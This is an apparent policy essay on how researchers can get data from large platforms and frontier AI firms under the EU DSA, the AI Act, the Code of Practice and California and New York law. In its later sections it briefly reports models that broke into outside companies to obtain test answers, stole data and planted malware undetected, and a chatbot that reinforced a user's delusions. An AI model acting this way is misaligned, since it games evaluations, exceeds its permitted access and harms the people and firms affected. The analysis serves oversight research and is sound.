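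In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the Register a presidential appointee and end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office. Mullin (2026) criticised the bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. Choosing the Register would give the president more influence over which kinds of research stay lawful from one round to the next.

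Congress could also make some exemptions permanent, so that they would not need renewal in each round. At a hearing in May 2026, Perlmutter said the time was ripe to consider this for some of them, including the one for repairing farm machinery, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. Security research would be an obvious candidate, since the Librarian has granted or renewed its exemption in every round since 2015 and has mostly made it broader.

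## How does Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act work, and what has it delivered?

Copyright exceptions and DMCA exemptions mostly govern what researchers may do with things they already have. Article 40 of the DSA goes further by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data. The duty to share public data has applied since 2023 and has led to some access, many refusals and one large fine. The duty to share non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025 and had apparently produced no data by mid-September 2026.

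### Two routes to data

The two duties have separate procedures, and researchers usually refer to them by paragraph number.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts about an election | How many people read a search page and leave without clicking a link |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Independent researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
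| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company is established |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying those risks, or the company's measures against them |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, after which the regulator sets a date for delivery |
| Duty to publish | None | Results must be free to the public |

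The regulator in the right-hand column is a *Digital Services Coordinator*, and each member state has one. A researcher the coordinator approves under Article 40(4) is a *vetted researcher* for the approved project only.

Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks, which the act defines broadly to cover illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. A study of whether a video app's recommendations worsen eating disorders clearly fits, but a study of how slang spreads on the same app may not. The risk has to arise in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere, as a policy paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute points out.

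Regulators have stronger rights than researchers. Under Article 40(1), they can demand data for their own supervision (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*). They can also make a company explain its algorithms. A vetted researcher should receive documentation with the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes, but has no general right to question the company's engineers.

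### Public data and the company's decision

A researcher who wants public data applies to the company that holds it. She might ask to use an API that returns every public post containing a candidate's name. The company then checks whether she is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding, can keep the data secure and needs the data she requested. This gives the company a good deal of discretion, even though her findings may embarrass it.

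In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, used this route to make a "mass data access request" jointly with the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory. The groups wanted Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and X to send more than 20 research organisations regular lists of the most-viewed content in each member state. AlgorithmWatch said it was prepared to challenge any refusals.

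The Collaboratory, a German initiative, also tracks how companies respond to applications. By July 2026 it had recorded 46 applications, of which companies had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok had approved 11 of its 13, while the other companies combined had approved nine of 33. X had rejected 11 of its 23. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative because researchers report the outcomes themselves, but it can still show that a researcher's chances depend heavily on which company she wants to study.

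Even after approval, there is "no guarantee that the data is good", according to L. K. Seiling, the Collaboratory's coordinator. Researchers often can't reproduce the data a colleague obtained through an API, which makes it hard to check her work for errors.

A researcher whose application fails can complain to a national coordinator or to the European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest services. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission uses complaints to look for systematic breaches and does not rule on individual cases. A complaint may therefore help build a case against a platform without getting the researcher the data.

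### Enforcement against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, using misleading blue checkmarks, and keeping a poor archive of advertisements.

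According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had used restrictive eligibility rules, reviewed applications slowly and imposed tight quotas. In its decision, the Commission rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk" and concluded that, under Article 40(12), a platform can't use high prices to restrict research, refuse people because of their affiliation or location, or forbid scraping by contract.

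The last point could matter a lot, because Article 40(12) doesn't mention contracts. On the Commission's reading, the provision works partly like the contract override in EU copyright law, so a qualifying researcher could collect public posts herself even if the terms of service prohibit it. She would then depend much less on the quality of the company's API.

X had until mid-April 2026 to submit an action plan, and in February 2026 it challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. Such cases can be slow. The retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the DSA in the same court in mid-2023, lost in September 2025, and is still waiting for a ruling on its appeal, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

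The Commission settled with the online marketplace AliExpress instead. It opened proceedings in March 2024 and in June 2025 accepted commitments that covered researchers' access to public data, among other things. The commitments are legally binding, so AliExpress risks a fine if it breaks them. Researchers got a promise of better access in about 15 months, less time than the X case took to produce a decision. But a settlement gives other companies less guidance on what the law requires than a decision does.

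In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Meta case also concerns how users report content and appeal against moderation decisions. The companies can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine them. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of public-data access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was the one on X.

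Approval rates can be an incomplete measure of compliance. TikTok had approved most of the applications in the tracker, but the Commission still found problems with the access it provided.

### Suing a platform in Berlin

Researchers can also try to enforce Article 40(12) themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, sued X for access to public posts about Germany's election of 23 February 2025. Earlier that month, a Berlin court ordered X to provide it. X contested the order, and well after the election the court lifted it, finding that the case had not been urgent enough for an injunction.

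The group sued again over Hungary's April 2026 election, and in February a higher Berlin court ordered X to give it access. That is a much better result for researchers, because the order concerned one organisation's request and came before the vote. But suing costs money and requires lawyers willing to test a new law. The EU's own courts have also not clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA at all, as Peers noted in an October 2026 update. If those courts rule that private parties cannot, researchers will again have to rely on the Commission.

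### One application for non-public data

AlgorithmWatch was among the first to use the other route. Google Search had begun to show AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the links. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that readers satisfied with the summary will stop visiting the news sites it draws on. Some summaries were also wrong. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch saw several that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor.

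Outsiders can collect the summaries, but they can't see what people do after reading them. So in the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page. Article 40(4) is meant for specific questions like this, which only the company's internal data can answer.

**Eligibility.** The applicant must belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it. Under the DSA's preamble, this can include civil society groups that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, so a group like AlgorithmWatch doesn't have to be a university to qualify. The applicant must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project and promise to publish the results free of charge. A journalist without a research affiliation can't use this route, though she may be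 able to join a university's project.

AlgorithmWatch has to explain how lost visits to news sites relate to a systemic risk under the DSA, which is fairly easy because the act lists freedom of expression and information among the fundamental rights at risk. Showing that it needs each item of data is harder. Weekly click rates for different kinds of search might answer the question, in which case the regulator would have little reason to approve access to individual users' search histories. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, also tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

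**The data protection plan.** Applicants must describe how they will keep the data secure and confidential. If they ask for personal data, they must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it. The Irish regulator also recommends one when researchers are unsure whether it is required, and suggests that they talk to their institution's data protection officer before they start.

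Researchers apply for vetting through an online portal run by the Commission. They can send the application to the national coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company is established. AlgorithmWatch sent its application concerning Google to the German coordinator. Because Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, the German coordinator can give only an initial assessment, and the Irish coordinator makes the final decision. The Irish coordinator accepts documents in English or Irish, so a team that writes its application in German may have to translate it.

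Within 80 working days of the application (about four months), the Irish regulator should either ask the company for the data or explain to the researchers why it won't. The regulator can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date, so the limit is not very firm. It can also consult independent experts. Ireland's statute, reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), requires the regulator to give written notice of whether it has granted or refused vetted status.

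If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a *reasoned request* that specifies the data, the delivery date and how the researchers will get access. The company has no duty to provide anything under Article 40(4) until it receives this request. In Hohfeld's terms, a researcher who writes to Google directly has no claim to internal data, because only the regulator has the power to create one. The regulator also publishes an overview of each request, which should help later applicants see what others have obtained.

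**Grounds for an amendment.** The company then has 15 days to ask for changes on either of two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Google might argue, for example, that detailed click records would help website owners manipulate its rankings.

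A company that objects to a request must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial considerations can justify changing the method of access but don't automatically justify refusing it. Google, for example, might have to let the researchers analyse the click records on a secure server instead of sending them a file. If Google claimed that it had no such records, the regulator should be able to examine whether this was true and whether the gap was permanent.

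A company that thinks the researchers are not entitled to any data may go to court instead. The Irish law firm Matheson, which has briefed clients on the process, advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the company might have to challenge the request under Irish law soon after receiving it, because the time limits are tight.

The company can also ask for mediation. The regulator can decline to take part and isn't bound by the outcome. It can also set time limits and end the process, so a company shouldn't be able to use mediation to delay access indefinitely.

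The researchers may receive the data through an interface or work with them in a secure environment. The company can't restrict their choice of analytical tools or make them delete data unless the reasoned request provides for it. The regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, keeps supervising the researchers and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions, for instance if a sponsor has acquired an interest in the results. Under the text of the article in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the coordinator both grants and withdraws vetted status.

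A request with one amendment would take about five months if everyone used all the time allowed, not counting mediation, a court case or the delivery period. A team that wants to study an election therefore has to apply long before the campaign begins.

### The first applications

The rules for non-public data were late. They depended on a *delegated act*, a detailed regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. AlgorithmWatch had expected to be able to use the route from 17 February 2024, and that day it filed a request about the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The Commission did not adopt the act until 2 July 2025, and Parliament and the member states then had three months to object.

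The Commission used some of that time to test the system. Several coordinators ran a pilot with researchers funded by the European Research Council, according to its *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Albert and Leerssen's *Workshop Report* describes a March 2025 meeting where researchers prepared by discussing how to frame their proposals, comply with the rules and support one another.

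Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. The applications covered subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said they were under assessment. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted an official in the Commission's DSA team as saying that nobody had yet obtained access.

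At least one application had already failed. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi described their own rejection in March (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026) and offered advice to later applicants. Matheson mentions a report of one rejection by the Irish regulator, which may be the same case, and adds that the regulator had not yet sent any company a reasoned request.

Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, spoke about Article 40 at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September. According to the account of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), coordinators had apparently still not approved any applications under Article 40(4), and were going through several rounds of questions with researchers before even considering approval.

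But in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, published twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that AlgorithmWatch is "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to investigate AI Overviews. If so, AlgorithmWatch would have received the first known approval.

This is probably a loose description of the application. AlgorithmWatch says that it asked for data and that the German coordinator had to assess the request, but doesn't mention an approval. Access to Google's data would also require a reasoned request from Ireland, and the official's statement in May rules out access before then. The Irish regulator could have approved the application over the summer, but Weller's account makes that unlikely. There had probably been no approvals by mid-September, and therefore no deliveries.

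The 20 approvals in the Collaboratory's tracker don't contradict this, because they were companies' decisions on public data.

Nearly eleven months without an approval is a poor start, and it would use up almost half of a researcher's two-year grant. AlgorithmWatch filed at the end of October 2025, so the 80 working days ran out around the end of February. Regulators may have had good reasons to extend the limit. These are the first cases of their kind, and an early mistake could expose people's private data or give a company grounds to challenge the whole process. The assessments are also difficult. Matheson points out that the Irish regulator has to judge confidentiality, security, copyright, privacy law and the scientific purpose of a project, often with a research institution, an expert and a mediator involved.

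Ireland is also a bottleneck. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025), and the list has since grown to include ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. The regulator expected many applications, so it encouraged EU researchers to go through their national coordinators first. This spreads out the early work, but the Irish regulator still makes all the final decisions for those 15 services.

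### Who wants the data?

To estimate demand in advance, the Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers in the second quarter of 2025 about their needs, readiness to apply and the barriers they faced. Matheson, writing for companies that may receive requests, says survey evidence shows strong interest in the process.

It is hard to forecast applications from that interest, because researchers who answer a survey about data access are likely to care about it more than their colleagues do, and the survey took place before anyone had seen how much work an application involved. A year later, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, fewer than half the number of people who took part in the Irish survey. The comparison is rough because one application can represent a large team, but it suggests that many interested researchers were waiting or had given up.

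The paperwork probably deters some researchers. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) lists complex and slow vetting first among the obstacles. Researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is not bound by its own guidance to applicants, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), which recommends that they get independent legal advice. A large university may have a lawyer who can help, but a small institute may have to pay for one before it knows whether it will receive any data.

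### What counts as data?

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that this lets companies read the word narrowly. They tend to take it to mean existing datasets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences often need other material, such as the text of individual conversations or documents showing how moderators apply a rule.

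A researcher who wants to know why a platform removes certain health advice might need to see the posts themselves and the instructions that moderators followed. A spreadsheet could tell her how many posts the platform removed each week. But if the company withholds the instructions because it considers them documents and not data, she may get an accurate count without learning why the posts were removed.

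The law firm Hogan Lovells takes a more favourable view and credits the delegated act with clear guidelines on eligible types of data. The act's preamble gives useful examples, including records of what individual users saw, data about content moderation and the results of tests that companies run on new features before launch. Researchers had asked for these test results because companies constantly show different versions of a product to different users and measure how they react. The examples should make it hard for a company to insist that only published statistics count. But they don't settle how far "data" extends to memos, design discussions or staff training, and no regulator or court seems to have decided this yet.

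Researchers also have to know what to ask for, so companies are supposed to publish *data catalogues*, which describe the data they hold and how it is organised. The catalogues should cover data on the risks each company has identified and on its measures against them. They don't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't listed.

So far the catalogues have not been much help. Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, and GESIS was preparing a public monitor to compare them. Without a good catalogue, an applicant has to guess what a company records. If she asks for "the number of searches that end without a click" and the company measures something slightly different, it can reply that it doesn't have the data. It would still have to propose an alternative, but she couldn't easily tell whether it was the best one available. Weller recommended work by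 Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data platforms hold internally. Former employees could probably help in the same way.

Search engines are a particular problem because researchers know less about their internal data than about social media data. Many researchers have spent years working with social media APIs and may request only the kinds of data those APIs used to provide.

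Companies and researchers also disagree about the line between public and non-public data. For example, a Facebook group might have half a million members but require approval to join. A company could treat posts in that group as private and refuse a request for them under Article 40(12). The researcher would then need vetting and a reasoned request to study them.

### Privacy and security

Companies have objected to Article 40(4), arguing that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller replied that some of these companies regularly sell data. This is a fair criticism of their motives, but it doesn't remove the risk to users.

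In 2006 the internet company AOL published, for research, about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users. It had replaced their names with numbers, but *New York Times* reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. The data AlgorithmWatch wants from Google could carry a similar risk if it included individual searches. Records of private messages or health-related browsing would be more sensitive.

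The DSA deals with these risks mainly by controlling how researchers get the data. A regulator can approve aggregated numbers for one project and require a *secure processing environment* for another, where researchers run their analysis on a protected server without receiving a copy of the data. AOL's mistake would have been much less serious if researchers could have studied the searches only this way. Applicants must also follow recognised information security standards, and regulators can cut off anyone who no longer meets the conditions. These safeguards seem a good answer to most of the companies' concerns, but nobody can judge them in practice until the first data arrives.

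The GDPR need not prevent this sharing either. It allows a company to process personal data when the law obliges the company to, and a reasoned request creates such an obligation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has accepted similar reasoning for another part of the DSA. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, say that a platform's duty to protect minors can justify processing their data if the platform shows that this is necessary and proportionate. A company probably couldn't use a reasoned request to justify sharing far more data than the request required.

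According to the guidelines, a platform that identifies systemic risks in its service will also probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The platform's assessment doesn't replace the researcher's own, but it would help a regulator judge a claim that a dataset is too sensitive to share.

Secure environments take money and staff to run, and a second team that wants to check a result would need access to the same environment. If the company runs the server, it might be able to see what researchers are asking before they publish. The delegated act lets a third party host the data instead, which is the better choice when researchers are testing the company's claims about its risks.

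## Which laws already give outsiders access to frontier AI companies?

Article 40 of the DSA will soon apply to a frontier AI company. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the DSA's strictest duties (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to request ChatGPT's data by the same two routes they use for Google and TikTok.

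OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure was 120.4 million the previous September, already well above the threshold of 45 million (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). It was harder to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine.

The DSA's definition of a search engine, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format". ChatGPT does this when it searches the web and summarises what it finds, so the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

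### Does the designation cover conversations?

ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, from what it learned in training. It is unsettled whether the designation covers those answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the DSA should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the DSA may not apply, although misinformation could easily come up in that conversation.

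The narrow reading has a precedent. An EU official told Agence Europe that when the Commission designated Snapchat in 2023, it considered the social network and not the messaging service. Before ChatGPT's designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata similarly told Tech Policy Press that only some of ChatGPT's features were strictly search.

But ChatGPT is much harder to divide than Snapchat. Users type everything into the same box, and the model decides whether to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that it searched in response to 46% of queries. On the narrow reading, OpenAI's duties could apply to one reply in a conversation but not the next.

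There is also a textual argument for a broader reading of the act. Article 34(1) requires designated services to assess risks from the service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems", as reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). This wording matters because Article 40(4) covers only research on those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system in its own right.

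Even if that fails, the language model itself could be a related system, because it generates the search answers. The preamble to the EU's AI Act supports this reading, since it applies the DSA's risk-management rules to AI models embedded in designated services. A researcher could then study how the model's training affects its search answers, though perhaps not how it behaves in conversations that don't involve search.

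The Commission has not settled the matter. Its announcement mentions powers to examine "any related system", but only "where applicable". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that the Commission based its decision on the number of search users but designated simply "ChatGPT".

The broader reading seems to me better policy and at least as good legally, because nobody can properly assess a search answer without considering the model that wrote it. Still, the first applicants would be wise to ask about search, since OpenAI would have less to object to.

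The Commission could have avoided some of this uncertainty by also designating ChatGPT as a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse argued for treating it as both, partly because users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT for others to use. But platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its replies were somebody else's content, which might have helped OpenAI avoid responsibility for them.

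### What could a vetted researcher request from OpenAI?

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data. Most of them suit social media and shops, but several have close equivalents at OpenAI.

| Example in the preamble | What it might mean for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Data on content recommendations | Which websites ChatGPT retrieved for a type of question, how it ranked them and which it cited |
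| What individual users saw and how they engaged with it | Samples of queries and replies, probably only on a secure server |
| Data on moderation systems, including logs of changes | How often safety filters blocked a request or flagged a user in crisis, and when OpenAI changed them |
| Tests of new features before launch | Results of comparing two versions of a reply style or a memory feature |
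| Data on the targeting and price of advertisements | Which conversations led to which advertisements |

The last row became relevant only recently. Slaughter and May note that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation.

Mental health is probably the easiest research subject to justify, because the DSA lists serious harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a *New York Times* investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and use more ketamine.

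Suppose a researcher suspects that an update made ChatGPT more likely to agree with delusional users. She could ask for OpenAI's pre-launch test results, the dates of any changes to its filters, and the weekly share of conversations flagged for signs of psychosis. If that share doubled in the week of the update, she would have good reason for concern, but OpenAI might also have made the filter more sensitive that week. To find out which caused the increase, she would want to run the old and new models on the same conversations, and Article 40(4) doesn't clearly entitle her to do that.

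OpenAI could object that it doesn't have the data, since the old model's replies to her test conversations won't exist until somebody runs the model on them. The same problem affects much of the research described earlier. A record of how often a filter blocked requests is ordinary company data, but someone would have to run an experiment to get the activations for 3,000 new prompts.

I doubt a regulator would order OpenAI to release weights under a law that doesn't mention them. Weights and checkpoints already exist, and they are data in the sense that they are files of numbers, but nothing in the preamble's list resembles them. OpenAI could also object that handing them over would endanger its security and trade secrets. It would then have to propose an alternative, which might still give a researcher something useful, such as the results of tests OpenAI had already run on a checkpoint.

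Unreleased models are harder to access. A designated service has to assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, so test results for a new ChatGPT model might be available. But the model would probably be public by the time a regulator approved a request for them. A model that OpenAI uses only internally is not part of a service for people in the EU, so the DSA's risk rules probably don't cover it.

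The public-data route, Article 40(12), doesn't require vetting but may give researchers little data about ChatGPT. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On a social network that would include millions of posts, but ChatGPT conversations are private unless a user shares them, which leaves things like the public directory of custom versions of ChatGPT.

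Researchers could argue that search answers are publicly accessible too, because anyone can get one by asking. In its decision against X, the Commission took the view that a platform can't use its contract to forbid scraping public data. If that applied to search answers, a researcher could send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions about elections despite OpenAI's terms. That access would be valuable, but the argument stretches the idea of public data, and OpenAI would probably contest it.

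### Do loss of control and deception count as systemic risks?

Alignment researchers worry about a model that escapes human control or deceives its developers, and neither appears on the DSA's list of systemic risks.

A researcher could argue that the list of risks in Article 34(1) is open, because companies must assess "any systemic risks" and the assessment must "include" the listed ones. She could also rely on public security, which is on the list. Lorente and Gardhouse put phishing and help with designing biological threats under that heading. If people using ChatGPT to send phishing emails is a threat to public security, a ChatGPT agent that sends them unprompted is surely no less of one.

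Deception of users fits the list even more easily. A chatbot that deceives users about a vaccine or a polling station endangers public health or an election, regardless of why it does so. The list also covers consumer protection, so a researcher could study whether ChatGPT misleads customers about the products it recommends.

The main argument against including loss of control under the DSA is that the risk has to come from the designated service or its use. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to get the answers to a test they had been set. One model was already public and another was still in testing. The public model might bring part of the incident under the DSA, but no ChatGPT user was involved.

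The AI Act's preamble also suggests that lawmakers didn't expect the DSA to cover every danger from an AI model. It presumes that companies meet the AI Act's corresponding duties for embedded models by following the DSA, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. A cautious regulator could conclude that loss of control belongs under the AI Act.

I think deception of users would qualify if the application tied it to a listed harm. Loss of control might qualify for agents that people in the EU can use through ChatGPT, but not for models used only inside the company. A model that deceives only its developers would be the hardest case, even though alignment researchers may care about it most. No regulator or court seems to have considered any of these questions.

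### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Article 92 empowers the Commission to evaluate these models. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office open an evaluation either to check whether a company is complying with the act, if the documents the office has obtained aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a systemic risk investigation by sending the office a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

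The article mentions only access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, also allows access to the weights and the servers that run the model. Evaluators may be able to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train its model on them.

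On paper, this is better access than any outside evaluator is known to have had at OpenAI, and the company can't negotiate it down. It would allow most of the experiments that Article 40 of the DSA doesn't clearly cover. The biggest doubt is whether it covers models that companies don't release. The AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that some models used for purely internal processes fall outside it. But the implementing regulation lets the Commission block a release in urgent cases, so its powers can sometimes apply before a model is released.

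Under Article 92, the Commission decides which model to evaluate and why, so researchers can't apply to evaluate a model to answer their own questions. Experts can answer a call for expressions of interest and join a standing list from which the Commission can choose. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

The independence rules may exclude some of the best candidates, since few people may be both experienced and free of recent ties to AI companies. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the company under evaluation, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with AI companies. Such an agreement doesn't automatically disqualify them, but a company could use it to object to their appointment. Evaluators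 who learned the work through voluntary access may therefore have to explain why that access hasn't compromised them.

Appointed experts must also keep sensitive information confidential, and the implementing regulation gives them no right to publish their findings. These limits are reasonable for an investigation that could end in a fine, but other researchers may learn little from it.

### What the Code of Practice promises

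*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that companies can voluntarily adopt to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and its description of that risk includes deception. Alignment research therefore has a much clearer place under the code than under the DSA.

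The code has two sets of terms for outside evaluators. One requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk before release. A company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it could not find an evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators' access can include activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but the company appoints the evaluators.

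The terms that apply after a model's release come closer to giving researchers a right of access. Signatories commit to giving "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market. This includes its chain of thought, if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, so researchers can apply without an invitation and know how the company will judge them.

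Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. This is very close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024. Evaluators must meet several conditions:

- They can't deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or misuse people's confidential data.
- They can't use their findings to threaten the company or others.
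- They must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

The limit on delay is especially useful. The published excerpts from OpenAI's earlier contracts set no deadline for its approval. A company can still ask for a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a systemic risk materially worse. An unfixed alignment flaw could meet that condition for a long time.

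The weak point is the word "adequate". A company could admit three evaluators and call that adequate, or write criteria that only large, established organisations can meet. The promise about retaliation covers evaluators the company admits under these terms, but doesn't clearly protect an ordinary customer who tests the model through her own account. A rejected researcher also has no grounds to sue, because in practice the company owes the commitment to the regulator and not to her. She can tell the AI Office, which can raise the matter with the company.

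The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, which need not include accepting applications from researchers.

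### What California and New York require

The two leading American state laws make companies disclose information and report incidents. Neither gives outsiders a right to test a model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can meet this last requirement by saying so.

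The law does require companies to disclose internal matters that the DSA doesn't cover. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

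California's statute covers a version of the behaviour that alignment researchers most want to study. But the reports go to the state, and the statute exempts them from public records requests, so researchers will see anonymised summaries at best. Researchers can report incidents themselves, since the state must also accept reports from the public, but they have no right to the records that would help them find incidents.

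A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident. Freedman and Hadfield recount that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time. The models had stolen data from one company and planted malware at another.

SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, which could help with the problem that the dismissals at OpenAI exposed. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious dangers, or breaches of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

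New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach in most respects, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Researchers could learn more from those reports, but the office decides what goes into them.

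### What the federal bills would add

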